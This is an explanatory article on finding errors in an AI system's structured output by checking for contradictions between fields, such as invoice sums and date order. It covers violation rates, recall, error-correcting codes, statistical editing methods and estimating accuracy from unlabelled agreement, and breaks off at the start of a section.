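# Detecting errors from contradictions across the fields of an AI system's structured output

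## Structured outputs and the rules that link their fields

Structured output is output that an AI system gives as named fields with values instead of as free text. For example, a company might use such a system to read scanned invoices and return the net amount, the tax and the total as separate fields for its accounting software. Some of the values will be wrong, and usually somebody has to look at the scan to find out. But if the net amount and the tax do not add up to the total, at least one of the three figures is wrong, and a short program can detect this without the scan or the right figures.

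Checks for contradictions between fields need no labelled data and take very little computation, so they are attractive when there are more records than people can read. They also miss many errors, since the amounts on an invoice can add up to the stated total even if every one is wrong. The errors they catch depend on the rules that link the fields.

### Fields, records and schemas

Most structured output comes in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text format that began on the web. Droettboom (2023), in *Understanding JSON Schema*, lists its few building blocks: text in quotation marks, numbers, true or false, an empty value written "null", lists in square brackets, and objects, which are sets of names and values in curly brackets. Here is an invented invoice as an AI system might return it:

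```json
{
  "net_amount": 1200.00,
  "tax_rate": 20,
  "tax": 240.00,
  "total": 1440.00,
  "invoice_date": "2026-03-02",
  "due_date": "2026-04-01"
}
```

Each line between the brackets is a field. The six fields together make a record, which is the full set of values the system gives for one item. The tax rate is in percent, and the dates are written as year, month, day.

The same information can be recorded in different formats. In Droettboom's example, George Washington's birthday can appear as "February 22, 1732" or "1732-02-22", and his address can fill one field or four. Both versions are acceptable as data, but a program written for one will fail on the other. A schema fixes the format in advance by specifying which fields a record must have and what type of value each may hold. For the invoice, the schema requires four numbers and two dates.

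AI companies now build schemas into their products. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Structured outputs*, gives the example of an email in which John Smith asks for a demonstration of the Enterprise plan. The model turns the email into four fields: name, email address, plan, and whether the sender wants a demonstration (true or false). This relies on constrained decoding. A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and the software restricts which token can come next so that the output must fit the schema. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes several toolkits that do this by masking invalid tokens. Anthropic guarantees valid syntax, the right field types and no missing required fields. OpenAI guarantees much the same in its own *Structured outputs*, except when the model refuses to answer or reaches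 its length limit.

A record can fit the schema and still contain false values. If the model had written 1400.00 as the total, the record would still fit, because 1400.00 is a number. The developer can't add a rule for the sum to the schema, because JSON Schema, the standard language for such descriptions, has no way to add two fields and compare the result with a third. Its if-then keyword can tie one fixed value to another. Droettboom concludes that a complex format needs two phases of validation, one for structure and one for meaning, and that checking meaning will probably require a general-purpose programming language.

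Developers often run the phases in that order, so a record is checked against the cross-field rules only after every field has passed on its own. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine language models, used this order. Of the attempts it counted, 2,875 reached the cross-field stage, and none broke any of the study's four cross-field rules. This result is only partly reassuring, because only one or two of the rules applied to each attempt, and another 1,122 attempts failed before reaching that stage.

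### Kinds of rule

A rule, or constraint, is a statement that links two or more fields and that every true record is expected to satisfy. A contradiction is a set of field values in one record that breaks a rule. Invoices are a good source of examples because their rules are already written down. According to the European Commission, the European standard on electronic invoicing, EN 16931, came out in 2017. Peppol's *Schematrons* explains that the standard comes with automated rules that check data consistency and tax logic, among other things. Peppol, a network for exchanging invoices and other business documents across borders, publishes a list of well over a hundred rules. Many of them concern only one field, such as the rule that an invoice must have a number, but the relevant ones here link several fields.

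The simplest rule linking an invoice's fields is that the net amount plus tax equals the total. Peppol lists this rule as *BR-CO-15* and classes a breach as "fatal". The machine-readable test rounds the sum to two decimals before comparing it with the total. For example, if the net amount is 1,200 and the tax is 240, the total should be 1,440, so a total of 1,400 would be a contradiction.

Other rules concern the order of dates. Peppol requires an invoicing period to end on or after its start date, and a due date similarly should not come before the invoice date. Suppose the paper invoice gives its due date, 1 April, in the American style as 04/01/2026, and the system reads it as 4 January. The due date then precedes the invoice date of 2 March, and the check catches the mistake. If the system instead misreads the invoice date, 03/02/2026, as 3 February, the dates are still in order and the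 check finds nothing.

A mutual exclusion rule means that two fields or labels cannot appear together. For example, a European invoice may state the date on which value added tax (VAT) becomes chargeable or a code from which the reader can work out that date, but not both. Similarly, if a document is labeled both "invoice" and "credit note", at least one label is wrong.

Categories can also nest, which creates rules of implication. If an expense record has the narrow type "taxi fare", its broad group must be "travel", though a record in the "travel" group can have a different type. Implications can link other kinds of field too. One rule on Peppol's list is that an invoice line marked exempt from VAT must have a VAT rate of zero.

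Some properties take at most one value. For example, a person has one date of birth and an invoice has one date of issue. This links two fields when the system records the same property in both, such as an issue date read from the top of the page and again from the payment slip at the bottom. If the two dates differ, at least one is wrong. Peppol has a stricter rule for VAT-exempt goods. An invoice that contains any must have exactly one entry for them in its VAT breakdown.

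Finally, a field may be derived from others, so that anyone who knows the others can work it out. The tax on the invoice is the net amount times the rate, divided by 100 and rounded to two decimals: 1,200 × 20 / 100 = 240. The derivation need not be numerical. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, a collection of extraction tasks for language models, include a record about two film directors. The model receives two passages from Wikipedia and the question whether Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito have the same nationality. Leaving out a free-text field for the reasoning, the correct record is:

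```json
{
  "directors": [
    {"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "American"},
    {"name": "Ciro Ippolito", "nationality": "Italian"}
  ],
  "are_same_nationality": false
}
```

The last field adds no information because it can be worked out from the two nationalities, but this redundancy makes it useful for checking. If a model returned "American", "Italian" and true, a reader could tell that the record was wrong without the Wikipedia passages. The record would still fit the schema, which only requires that field to be true or false. Singh and colleagues score each value against the correct one and do not use the link between the fields.

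Even this small rule takes some care to program. A record about two Americans might give one nationality as "American" and the other as "United States", with true in the last field. A program that compares the two values letter by letter would wrongly report a contradiction.

### Three meanings of "consistency"

Researchers in this field use the word "consistency" for at least three different properties, which causes a lot of confusion. The first is fit with the schema. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* calls this "schema consistency" and lists "cross field semantic consistency" as a separate requirement. The second is repeated-sample agreement, which is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. The third is compatibility among the fields of a single record, which is the property that contradictions between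 fields violate.

Schema validity, agreement between runs and compatibility between fields can easily occur without one another. A model may read the invoice total as 1,400 on all five runs. The outputs then all fit the schema and agree perfectly, but the record contradicts itself. A model might also return 1,200, 240 and 1,440 on one run and 1,000, 200 and 1,200 on the next. The fields within each record are compatible, but the two records agree only on the rate and the dates.

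Some definitions combine several of these. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) separates an output's format from its consistency, but counts an output as consistent if it does not contradict itself, the model's earlier statements or known facts about the domain. The last condition concerns whether the output is true, and testing it requires information from outside the record.

### Incorrect and inconsistent

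In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) call a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with what is known to be true, and call predictions inconsistent if they break a known rule. Finding inconsistent predictions therefore requires only the rule, not the correct answer.

In Li and colleagues' own case, a model has to label pairs of sentences as entailment (the first sentence implies the second), contradiction (they cannot both be true) or neutral. One example uses the sentences "John is on a train to Berlin", "John is traveling to Berlin" and "John is having lunch in Berlin". If the first entails the second and the second contradicts the third, then the first must contradict the third. The three labels behave like three fields of one record, linked by this rule. Li and colleagues ran a model on sentence triples that nobody had labelled.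 Although the model scored about 90% on a standard test of the task, it broke the rule in about 46% of the cases where its own labels met the "if" part.

The phrase "met the 'if' part" matters when counting. A rule of the form "if exempt, then rate zero" holds trivially for every invoice that is not exempt. Li and colleagues therefore define two rates:

- the global violation rate, ρ = records that break a rule / all records
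- the conditional violation rate, τ = records that break a rule / records that meet the "if" part of a rule

Suppose 20 of 200 invoices carry the exempt label and 5 of those 20 have a rate above zero. Then ρ is 5/200, or 2.5%, and τ is 5/20, or 25%. The gap can be as wide in practice. One rule in the study was that if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. A model trained on two large labelled collections broke it in 18.1% of all pairs, but in 59.6% of the pairs where the rule applied. A model can also lower ρ without getting better, by avoiding the label that triggers the rule.

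Li and colleagues add that a known answer can also be written as a rule whose "if" part is always true and whose "then" part gives the correct label for the example. When all the rules are of this kind, both rates equal the ordinary error rate, so incorrectness is a special case of inconsistency.

### Measuring a check

Measuring how well a check works does require an answer key, at least for a sample of records. An answer key is the set of known correct values that researchers score outputs against; many papers call it ground truth or gold annotations. A flag is a signal that a record probably contains an error. Suppose a company has an answer key for 100 invoices. The AI system got at least one field wrong in 20 of them, and a contradiction check flagged 10.

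| | Wrong records | Correct records | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| All | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The check's recall is the share of wrong records that it flags, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its precision is the share of flagged records that are wrong, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The two flags on correct records are false alarms. The 12 wrong records without a flag are coherent errors, meaning that their values break no rule. Neither recall nor precision is very informative alone, because a check that flagged all 100 invoices would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%.

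False alarms arise when a rule does not hold for every accurate record. For example, the rule that line amounts add up to the total before tax fails on any invoice with a discount on the whole order, so Peppol's version subtracts such discounts and adds any extra charges. The seller may also have made a mistake in the sum, in which case the record contradicts itself even though the AI system read the invoice correctly.

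Answer keys also contain errors. Singh and colleagues examined five random samples of 100 text records each and estimated that about 3% of their key was still wrong after people and a language model had reviewed it. They corrected the errors they found. The number of errors counted also depends on the definition of a match. Under their main measure, "United States" is an error where the key has "American".

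### Where the idea came from

Statistical offices were using such rules decades before language models existed. A census produces millions of forms, some with impossible answers, and the office can seldom go back and ask. In a 1976 article reprinted in the United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994), Ivan Fellegi of Statistics Canada and David Holt of the University of Southampton distinguished two kinds of checking rule, which they called "edits". The first kind applies to a single field, such as a rule that age must not be blank or negative. The second tests whether fields agree with one another. For example, a person under 15 should be single, and the acreages under each crop should add up to the total under cultivation. They observed that single-field edits follow directly from the questionnaire, while edits across fields usually require extensive knowledge of the subject. Some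 cross-field edits were judgements about what is plausible rather than strict rules, such as one requiring the value of an industry's production per hour worked to lie between two fixed limits. Fellegi and Holt also devised a method for repairing a faulty record by changing as few fields as possible.

Database designers adopted the same idea as integrity constraints, rules that the database software enforces whenever somebody adds or changes an entry, so that it rejects contradictory entries. Later systems built large collections of facts by reading the web. NELL, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started in 2010, used mutual exclusion between categories to filter what it extracted. If one page suggested that a name belonged to a city and another that it belonged to a person, the conflict was a reason to distrust one of them. Unlike the forms that people had filled in at the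 statistical offices, these entries were written by a program, and no one read most of them.

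## What a contradiction proves and which errors escape it

When nobody reads the records, the number of records with contradictions may be the only evidence of how many are wrong, and it gives a minimum. Suppose an AI system has read 1,000 invoices, and in 60 of its records the net amount and the tax do not add up to the total. If all the paper invoices add up, each of those 60 records must differ from its invoice somewhere, so at least 60 records are wrong. Any number of the other 940, from none to all, could also be wrong.

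### The lower bound

Let C be the set of all records that satisfy the rules. For the sum rule, C contains the amounts 1,200, 240 and 1,440, but also 1,000, 200 and 1,200, and every other set of amounts that adds up. If the true record lies in C and the output lies outside it, they cannot be the same record, so the output is wrong. When every true record lies in C, it follows that

- share of wrong records ≥ share of records that break a rule

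The right-hand side is the global violation rate that Li and colleagues use.

If the seller made a mistake in the sum, even a perfect copy of the invoice contradicts itself. Let d be the share of items whose true record breaks a rule. At most a share d of the outputs can be accurate and contradictory at once, so

- share of wrong records ≥ share of records that break a rule − d

If 1% of sellers' invoices have a wrong sum, the minimum number of wrong records among the 1,000 falls from 60 to 50. It falls by fewer than 10 if the system also misread some of the faulty invoices, since those records are wrong anyway. But if the company has no idea how large d is, the 60 contradictions don't prove that any record is wrong, because all 60 records could be accurate copies of bad invoices.

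The same data can't give a higher minimum without further assumptions, because any record in C could be the true one, and so every consistent record could be right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proves this for a related problem. Two language models judge pairs of claims, one claim at a time. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the same false claim, and a researcher can count such cases without knowing any arithmetic. In the paper's illustration, both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The count includes those 6 but misses the other 4, in which at least one model accepts only the false claim, because that looks the same as a right answer.

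Inferring more than the minimum requires assumptions about how errors arise. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) uses a probabilistic model with such assumptions to estimate each classifier's error rate from logical rules.

### A calculation with two fields

The lower bound may be close to the true error rate or far below it. A small example shows what makes the difference. Suppose a system sorts documents with two yes-or-no fields: A for "invoice" and B for "credit note". The document is an invoice, so the true record has A = yes and B = no. The system gets each field wrong 10% of the time, and an error in one field makes an error in the other neither more nor less likely. There are four possible outputs:

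| Output | Probability | Record | Rule "not both" | Rule "exactly one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes, B no | 81% | correct | passes | passes |
| A yes, B yes | 9% | wrong | flag | flag |
| A no, B no | 9% | wrong | passes | flag |
| A no, B yes | 1% | wrong | passes | passes |

In total, 19% of the records are wrong. The rule "not both" flags 9%, so its recall is 9/19, or 47%. The rule "exactly one" flags 18%, and its recall is 18/19, or 95%.

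The rule "not both" catches only a false yes, so it would miss most of the mistakes of a system that tends to overlook labels and rarely adds a wrong one. "Exactly one" catches a single error of either kind, a false yes or a false no, but it is valid only if every document is an invoice or a credit note. If some are delivery notes, the correct answer for those is "no" to both labels, and the rule wrongly flags it as an error.

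These results depend heavily on the two fields erring independently. Suppose instead that the system sometimes mistakes the whole document for a credit note, which swaps both fields at once. If all its errors are of this kind, each field is still wrong 10% of the time, but neither rule catches any of them.

Most real systems probably lie somewhere in between. If each field errs with probability p, the chance that both err is p² plus the correlation between the errors times p(1 − p). Gorbett and colleagues use a more general version of this formula for the errors of two models. With p at 10%, it gives:

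| Correlation of errors | Wrong records | Recall of "not both" | Recall of "exactly one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 47% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 31% | 62% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As the correlation rises, the errors occur in fewer records, so the share of wrong records falls. However, the share of all records that are wrong and pass "exactly one" rises from 1% to 5.5% to 10%. A company that watched only the contradiction rate would see it drop from 18% to 9% to 0%, and might conclude that the system had improved.

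Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two ways of getting a verdict from a language model. One can take its yes or no answer or use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. On four datasets, contradictions revealed 71–98% of the false claims that two models' answers had both accepted. For the probes, the figure was only 5–39% on three of the datasets. The probes were trained on both claims of each pair, which pushed them towards consistent verdicts, so when they were wrong, they were often wrong about both claims. Part of the gap came from the models' tendency to answer yes too often, which makes them accept both claims. After a correction for this tendency, contradictions revealed 30–78% of the shared errors in the answers.

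These percentages concern mistakes that two models share, so they do not apply to the recall of a check on one system's invoices. But they suggest that contradictions become less useful as a system gets better at satisfying the rules. The probes were more accurate than the answers overall, but their remaining errors were harder to detect. Language models' errors in different fields can also be correlated for other reasons, for example when one misreading affects several values.

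### Which rules are worth adding

No rule can catch an error in a field that it doesn't mention. If a record also contains the supplier's name and no rule refers to it, the system can get every name wrong without causing a contradiction. This limits recall. If a third of the wrong records have errors only in such fields, recall can't exceed two thirds, however good the rules for the amounts are.

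Adding a rule never lowers recall, since C can only shrink, but often it doesn't raise recall either. For example, "total minus tax equals net amount" is the sum rule rearranged, so it flags exactly the same records. A rule that doesn't just restate an existing one can also do harm if many accurate records violate it, since each of them becomes a false alarm.

*Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training* (Daumé, 2009) makes a similar distinction between correct and discriminating rules. A rule is correct if true outputs always satisfy it, and discriminating if an imperfect model's output is unlikely to satisfy it. A rule should be both, since one that accepts every output is correct but useless. At the other extreme, a rule that checks the output against an answer key leaves only the true record in C and has 100% recall.

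Daumé tested two rules on a program that finds names in news text, using sentences whose grammar was already known. One rule required every proper noun to be part of a name, and the other required every name to lie inside a noun phrase, such as "the president" or "George Bush". Daumé trained the program on 3,500 labelled sentences, ran it on several thousand more, and retrained it with the outputs that satisfied the rules. The program's F-score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, rose from 50.8 to 54.5 with the noun-phrase rule, to 58.1 with the proper-noun rule, and to 58.9 with both. The noun-phrase rule therefore added 3.7 points alone but only 0.8 when combined with the proper-noun rule, presumably because the two reject many of the same mistakes.

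### The comparison with error-detecting codes

Engineers have faced a similar problem in sending and storing data. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) describes two computers that Bell Telephone Laboratories built for the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Grounds. The computers had 8,900 relays between them, and two or three failed each day. The machines could detect these failures, but when they ran unattended at night and on weekends, a failure often halted the calculation. Hamming wanted codes that would let a machine correct errors as well as detect them.

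The simplest code in the paper is the parity check. To send the digits 1, 0, 1 and 1, the machine adds a fifth digit that makes the number of ones even, here another 1. If one digit flips, the number of ones becomes odd and the receiver can detect the error. If two digits flip, the number is even again and the receiver misses the error. Like the total on an invoice, the check digit adds no new information when everything is correct, but it has to be consistent with the rest.

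Hamming's analysis depends on the distance between valid messages, which is the number of positions in which they differ. If every two valid messages differ in at least two positions, a single error can't turn one into another, so the receiver will always detect it. If they differ in at least three, a message with one error is still closer to the original than to any other valid message, so the receiver can correct it.

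This explains the result for the two labels. "Not both" allows yes–no and no–no, which differ in only one field, so a single error can turn one into the other without being flagged. "Exactly one" allows only yes–no and no–yes, which differ in both fields, so it catches any error in just one field but misses errors in both.

The same reasoning works for the invoice. Under the sum rule alone, two different valid records differ in at least two amounts, so the rule catches any single wrong amount. If a second rule requires the tax to equal the net amount times the rate, any two different valid records differ in at least three of the four fields, apart from zero values and effects of rounding. A single error can then be located as well as detected. For example, if the system misreads the net amount as 1,300 but correctly reads the rate as 20%, the tax as 240 and the total as 1,440, both rules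 fail. Changing the net amount to 1,200 is the only single-field change that satisfies both.

Binary digits have only two values, so any two errors cancel out in a parity check. The sum rule on an invoice is much stronger in this respect, because amounts have many possible values and two unrelated misreadings will rarely cancel. But engineers choose check digits to catch the errors they expect on the line, whereas the rules on an invoice exist for tax purposes. If the system misplaces the decimal point in the same way in every amount and returns 12.00, 2.40 and 14.40, all three amounts are wrong but both rules still hold.

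Hamming also warns against spreading one check over too many digits, because a longer message is more likely to contain two errors. A message long enough to contain one error on average arrives intact about 37% of the time and contains exactly two errors about 18% of the time.

### How far to trust a record without a flag

A company that pays unflagged invoices without a further look will want to know how many of them are wrong. Let e be the share of all records that are wrong, r the recall of the check, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct records that the check flags. Among all records, a share e(1 − r) are wrong and escape the check, and a share (1 − e)(1 − f) are correct and pass it. Hence

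- chance that an unflagged record is wrong = e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

In the earlier example, 20 of 100 invoices were wrong, and the check flagged 8 of those and 2 of the 80 correct ones. Here e is 20%, r is 40% and f is 2.5%, so the formula gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.78), or 13%. Passing the check therefore lowers the chance of an error from 20% to 13%, which is too small an improvement to justify no longer looking for errors. In the two-label example, where 19% of records are wrong and there are no false alarms, 11% of the records that pass "not both" are wrong, compared with 1.2% of those that pass "exactly one".

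Passing a check lowers the chance that a record is wrong only if the rule flags wrong records at a higher rate (r) than correct ones (f). If the two rates are equal, passing doesn't change that chance.

The error rate matters as much as the quality of the check. With the same recall and false-alarm rate but only 2% of records wrong, an unflagged record has just a 1.2% chance of being wrong, even though the check still misses 60% of the errors. Precision drops from 80% to 25%, because there are now far more correct records to trigger false alarms for each wrong one. A company can't calculate recall from its flags alone, so it needs an answer key for a sample of its own documents, or for similar ones such as the receipts on which researchers have measured recall.

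### Finding the wrong field

A contradiction proves that at least one field in the broken rule is wrong, but not which one. If two broken rules have no field in common, at least two fields are wrong. Anything more specific requires a guess about which errors are likely.

In official statistics, the standard way to guess which fields are wrong comes from Fellegi and Holt (1976), who proposed changing the fewest fields needed to make the record satisfy every rule. They wanted to keep as much of the original data as possible, and they argued that if errors are rare, the smallest set of changes is more likely to include the fields that are actually wrong.

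Finding the smallest change is harder than it sounds. In one of Fellegi and Holt's examples, a census form describes a person aged 0–14 who is married and is the spouse of the head of the household. There are two rules:

- A person aged 0–14 must be single.
- The spouse of the head of the household must be married.

The form breaks only the rule about age. Changing "married" to "single" would satisfy that rule but break the other, because the head's spouse cannot be single. No marital status satisfies both rules, so together they imply that a person aged 0–14 cannot be the head's spouse. The form breaks this implied rule as well. Age is the only field in both broken rules, so the smallest change is to make the person older.

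Fellegi and Holt prove that this works in general. Once all the implied rules are on the list, any set of fields that includes at least one from each broken rule can be given new values that satisfy every rule. Implied rules never flag a record that the original rules would pass, so they don't improve recall, but they are needed to locate the error. There can be too many to generate in advance. Winkler and Chen (2002), of the US Census Bureau, mention situations with more than 10³⁰ distinct patterns. This isn't a problem for an invoice with only a few amounts.

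In *Editing and Estimation of Measurement Errors in Administrative and Survey Data*, Scholtus (2018) traces the criterion's assumption about errors to an earlier model, in which each field has its own chance of being wrong and errors in different fields occur independently. If that chance is 10% for every field, each additional wrong field makes an explanation nine times less likely, so there is good reason to prefer the explanation with the fewest wrong fields. If some fields are more reliable than others, statisticians give each field a confidence weight and look for the change with the smallest total weight.

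Here is a case where the assumption fails. The invoice has two pages. The first ends with a subtotal of 1,000 net and 200 tax, and the second gives the final figures of 1,200, 240 and 1,440. The system takes the net amount and the tax from the first page and the total from the second:

| Field | True value | Output | After the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net amount | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
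| Tax rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Tax | 240 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,440 | 1,440 | 1,200 |

The tax is 20% of the net amount, as it should be, but the two add up to 1,200 instead of 1,440. The only way to make the record consistent by changing a single field is to change the total to 1,200, so the method identifies the one amount that the system read correctly as the error. After this repair, the record has three wrong amounts instead of two and is no longer flagged, and later checks with the same rules won't detect the errors.

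The output has a Hamming distance of two from the true record and one from a false record. The two errors had the same cause, but the method treats them as independent.

Statistics Netherlands had the same problem with business surveys. According to *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization*, its human editors sometimes swapped the figures for a cost and the matching revenue, or moved part of an amount from one field to another. Either correction changes two fields, so an automatic method that minimises the number of changed fields may select a different one. Better confidence weights could prevent some of these differences between manual and automatic corrections, but the effects of the weights are hard to predict. The article instead proposes allowing for single errors that affect several fields. On the invoice, taking both amounts from the wrong page could then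 count as one error, the same as misreading the total.

### Keeping several suspects

It is often safer not to decide which field is wrong. Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) gives a general method for working out which parts of a faulty device could be to blame. It starts from conflict sets, which are groups of parts that cannot all be working properly, given what the device has done. A diagnosis is a set of parts that includes at least one from every conflict set and would no longer do so if any part were removed.

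Reiter's example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should return 0 and carry 1, but it returns 1 and carries 0. There are three possible diagnoses: one gate may have failed alone, or a second gate may have failed together with either a third or a fourth. Fellegi and Holt's criterion would select the single gate. Reiter keeps all three diagnoses and takes further measurements to decide between them.

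The method carries over to the two-page invoice if fields take the place of gates. The output was 1,000 net, 20%, 200 tax and 1,440 total. There are three smallest conflict sets:

- Net amount, tax and total, because 1,000 + 200 is not 1,440.
- Net amount, rate and total, because 1,000 plus 20% is not 1,440.
- Tax, rate and total, because a tax of 200 at 20% implies a net amount of 1,000 and so a total of 1,200.

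The total appears in all three conflicts, so it is a diagnosis by itself. Any two of the other three fields also include at least one from every conflict, which gives three more diagnoses: net amount and tax, net amount and rate, and tax and rate. The list now includes the true explanation, that the net amount and tax are both wrong. A clerk who confirms on the scan that the total is 1,440 can rule out the first diagnosis and then check the net amount.

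The list contains only minimal sets, so if all three amounts are wrong, it includes some of the wrong fields and leaves out the rest. If a record breaks no rule, the only diagnosis is that nothing is wrong, so a coherent error escapes here too. The original procedure for producing the list could also miss some diagnoses under certain conditions, and Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson published a corrected version.

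### Uncertain rules

The rules so far must hold by definition, but many useful rules are only usually true. Scholtus calls the first kind hard and the second soft. "Profit equals turnover minus costs" is a hard rule. "Profit is at most 60% of turnover" is a soft one, because a higher profit is unusual but possible. Programs for automatic editing have typically treated all rules as hard. Scholtus points out that their users must therefore either enforce the soft rules and change some values that were right, or drop them and miss errors that a human editor would notice.

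The lower bound shows how much a soft rule can prove. Suppose a company expects invoices to be due within 90 days, and 5% of its records break this rule. If it knows from past experience that 3% of genuine invoices allow more time, at least 2% of the records are wrong. If only 2% of the records break the rule, the bound is below zero and there may be no errors. A flag from a soft rule can still be a good reason to check a particular record, especially when accurate records seldom break the rule.

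Soft rules can also help to find the wrong field. Scholtus proposes that a repair must satisfy all the hard rules, but may leave soft rules broken at a price. The program looks for the repair with the lowest value of

- λ × (total weight of the changed fields) + (1 − λ) × (total weight of the soft rules still broken)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two parts. With λ at 1, the soft rules drop out and only the changed fields count.

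Suppose the supplier of the two-page invoice normally bills between 1,300 and 1,600 a month. The company makes this a soft rule with a weight of 1.5, gives every field a weight of 1, and sets λ to one half. Changing the total to 1,200 then carries a penalty of 0.5 for the field and 0.75 for the broken soft rule, or 1.25 altogether. Changing the net amount and the tax to 1,200 and 240 carries a penalty of only 1, for the two fields, so the program now chooses the right repair. The result depends on the weights. With a weight of 0.5 for the soft rule, the program would change the total again. Scholtus suggests asking experts for the weights, or deriving them from how often each soft rule failed in old data that people had already corrected.

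### Tolerances for rounding

A drawback of fixed weights is that a tiny violation counts as much as a huge one. Scholtus notes that human editors are more willing to overlook a small discrepancy. On invoices, they are often right to do so. For example, an invoice might list three items at 0.33 each, with 20% tax. The tax on one item is 0.066, which rounds to 0.07, so a seller who rounds each line gets a total tax of 0.21. A seller who calculates tax on the sum of 0.99 gets 0.198, which rounds to 0.20. A check that requires an exact match will raise a false alarm for one of these sellers, even though the system read every figure correctly.

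Computers usually store decimal fractions as approximations, so in many programming languages 0.1 + 0.2 is not exactly 0.3. Rounding to whole cents before the comparison, as Peppol does, solves this problem but does not help with the three items.

The usual solution is to allow a tolerance. Each figure that the seller rounds to the nearest cent can be off by up to half a cent. With three rounded lines and one rounded sum, the two ways of working out the tax can differ by at most two cents, so a difference of three cents is a real contradiction. The tolerance has to grow with the number of lines. Errors within the tolerance go undetected, for example when the system misreads the last digit of the tax by one.

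A tolerance in cents is usually better than one in percent. On a total of 1,440, a 1% tolerance allows an error of 14.40, so a system that misreads the total as 1,430 would pass the check.

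## Estimating error rates without an answer key

A company that has processed 1,000 invoices would usually rather have an estimate of how many records are wrong than a minimum. Contradictions alone can't provide that estimate. But if several systems process the same items, the company can estimate each system's error rate from their agreements and contradictions, given some assumptions about how the systems err.

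### Error rates from agreement

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the classic method for estimating how often doctors make mistakes when they have assessed the same patients and the right assessments are unknown. The method starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority view, and compares each doctor with it to estimate how often that doctor confuses one condition with another. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the more reliable doctors, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. The method assumes that among patients with the same true condition, one doctor's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

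Emmanouil Platanios of Carnegie Mellon University and several co-authors later wrote three papers with the title *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) start with a simple equation for two classifiers that answer the same yes-or-no question. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates and e₁₂ the share of items that both get wrong. The classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

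- agreement rate a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

Anyone can count the agreements, but the error rates are unknown. If the errors are independent, e₁₂ equals e₁ × e₂, and the equation becomes

- 2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Three classifiers give three such equations with three unknowns. Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8 and e₁ is 10%. Similarly, e₂ is 20% and e₃ is 30%.

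### When errors are not independent

Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016) use a question about politics to illustrate the weak point of relying on agreement. If eight out of ten people give the same answer, it seems likely to be right, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if all eight belong to one party and the other two to another.

The 2014 paper tested the formula on data from the web-reading system NELL. The task was to decide whether a noun phrase belongs to a category such as "river" or "beverage", with about 20,000 labelled phrases for each of 15 categories. One classifier used the adjectives that occur with the phrase, another the verbs, and a third the surrounding words, such as "mayor of". The paper reports that the estimated error rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, but it also describes this figure as a sum over the classifiers, in which case the average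 was lower. Some estimates were impossible or implied that a classifier was worse than chance, because the classifiers' errors were not independent. Checked against the labels, pairs of classifiers were wrong together roughly nine times as often as independence would predict.

Part of the reason may be that most phrases don't belong to a given category. Suppose 10% of phrases are cities, and two classifiers each miss half of the cities but never label another phrase as a city. Each has an error rate of 5%, so the formula predicts that both will be wrong on 0.25% of phrases. If their misses are independent among the cities, as Dawid and Skene assume, both miss a quarter of the cities. That is 2.5% of all phrases, ten times the formula's prediction.

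*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) similarly argues that the agreement equations are correct, but that the solution for independent classifiers factors terms that can't be factored. The paper's own solution gives each classifier a separate accuracy for each label. With three classifiers and two labels, the unknowns are six accuracies and the share of items with one of the labels, seven in total. The shares of the eight possible voting patterns must add up to 100%, so they provide seven equations. If the errors are independent, these equations leave two candidate solutions.

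Corrada-Emmanuel also uses the method's impossible estimates, such as an accuracy above 100% or one that no whole number of items could produce, to detect correlated errors. Majority voting can't reveal correlation this way because it always returns plausible figures. When groups of three classifiers that showed signs of correlation were discarded, the method's estimates were sometimes within about 1% of the true values, but even small correlations remained a problem.

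Platanios, Blum and Mitchell relaxed the assumption that classifiers err independently. Four classifiers have 15 unknown error rates, one for each classifier and each group of classifiers that might err together, but only 11 agreement equations, so infinitely many solutions fit. The method selects the one in which the errors are as close to independent as the observed agreements allow. On the NELL data, this cut the average deviation from 2.8 points to 0.5 and ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. The estimates were less accurate for classifiers that used brain scans to identify which of two passages of a novel somebody was reading, with a deviation of 11 points for four classifiers and 4.4 for eight.

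### Adding rules between categories

So far each category has stood alone. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) link them, so that contradictions between categories count as evidence as well.

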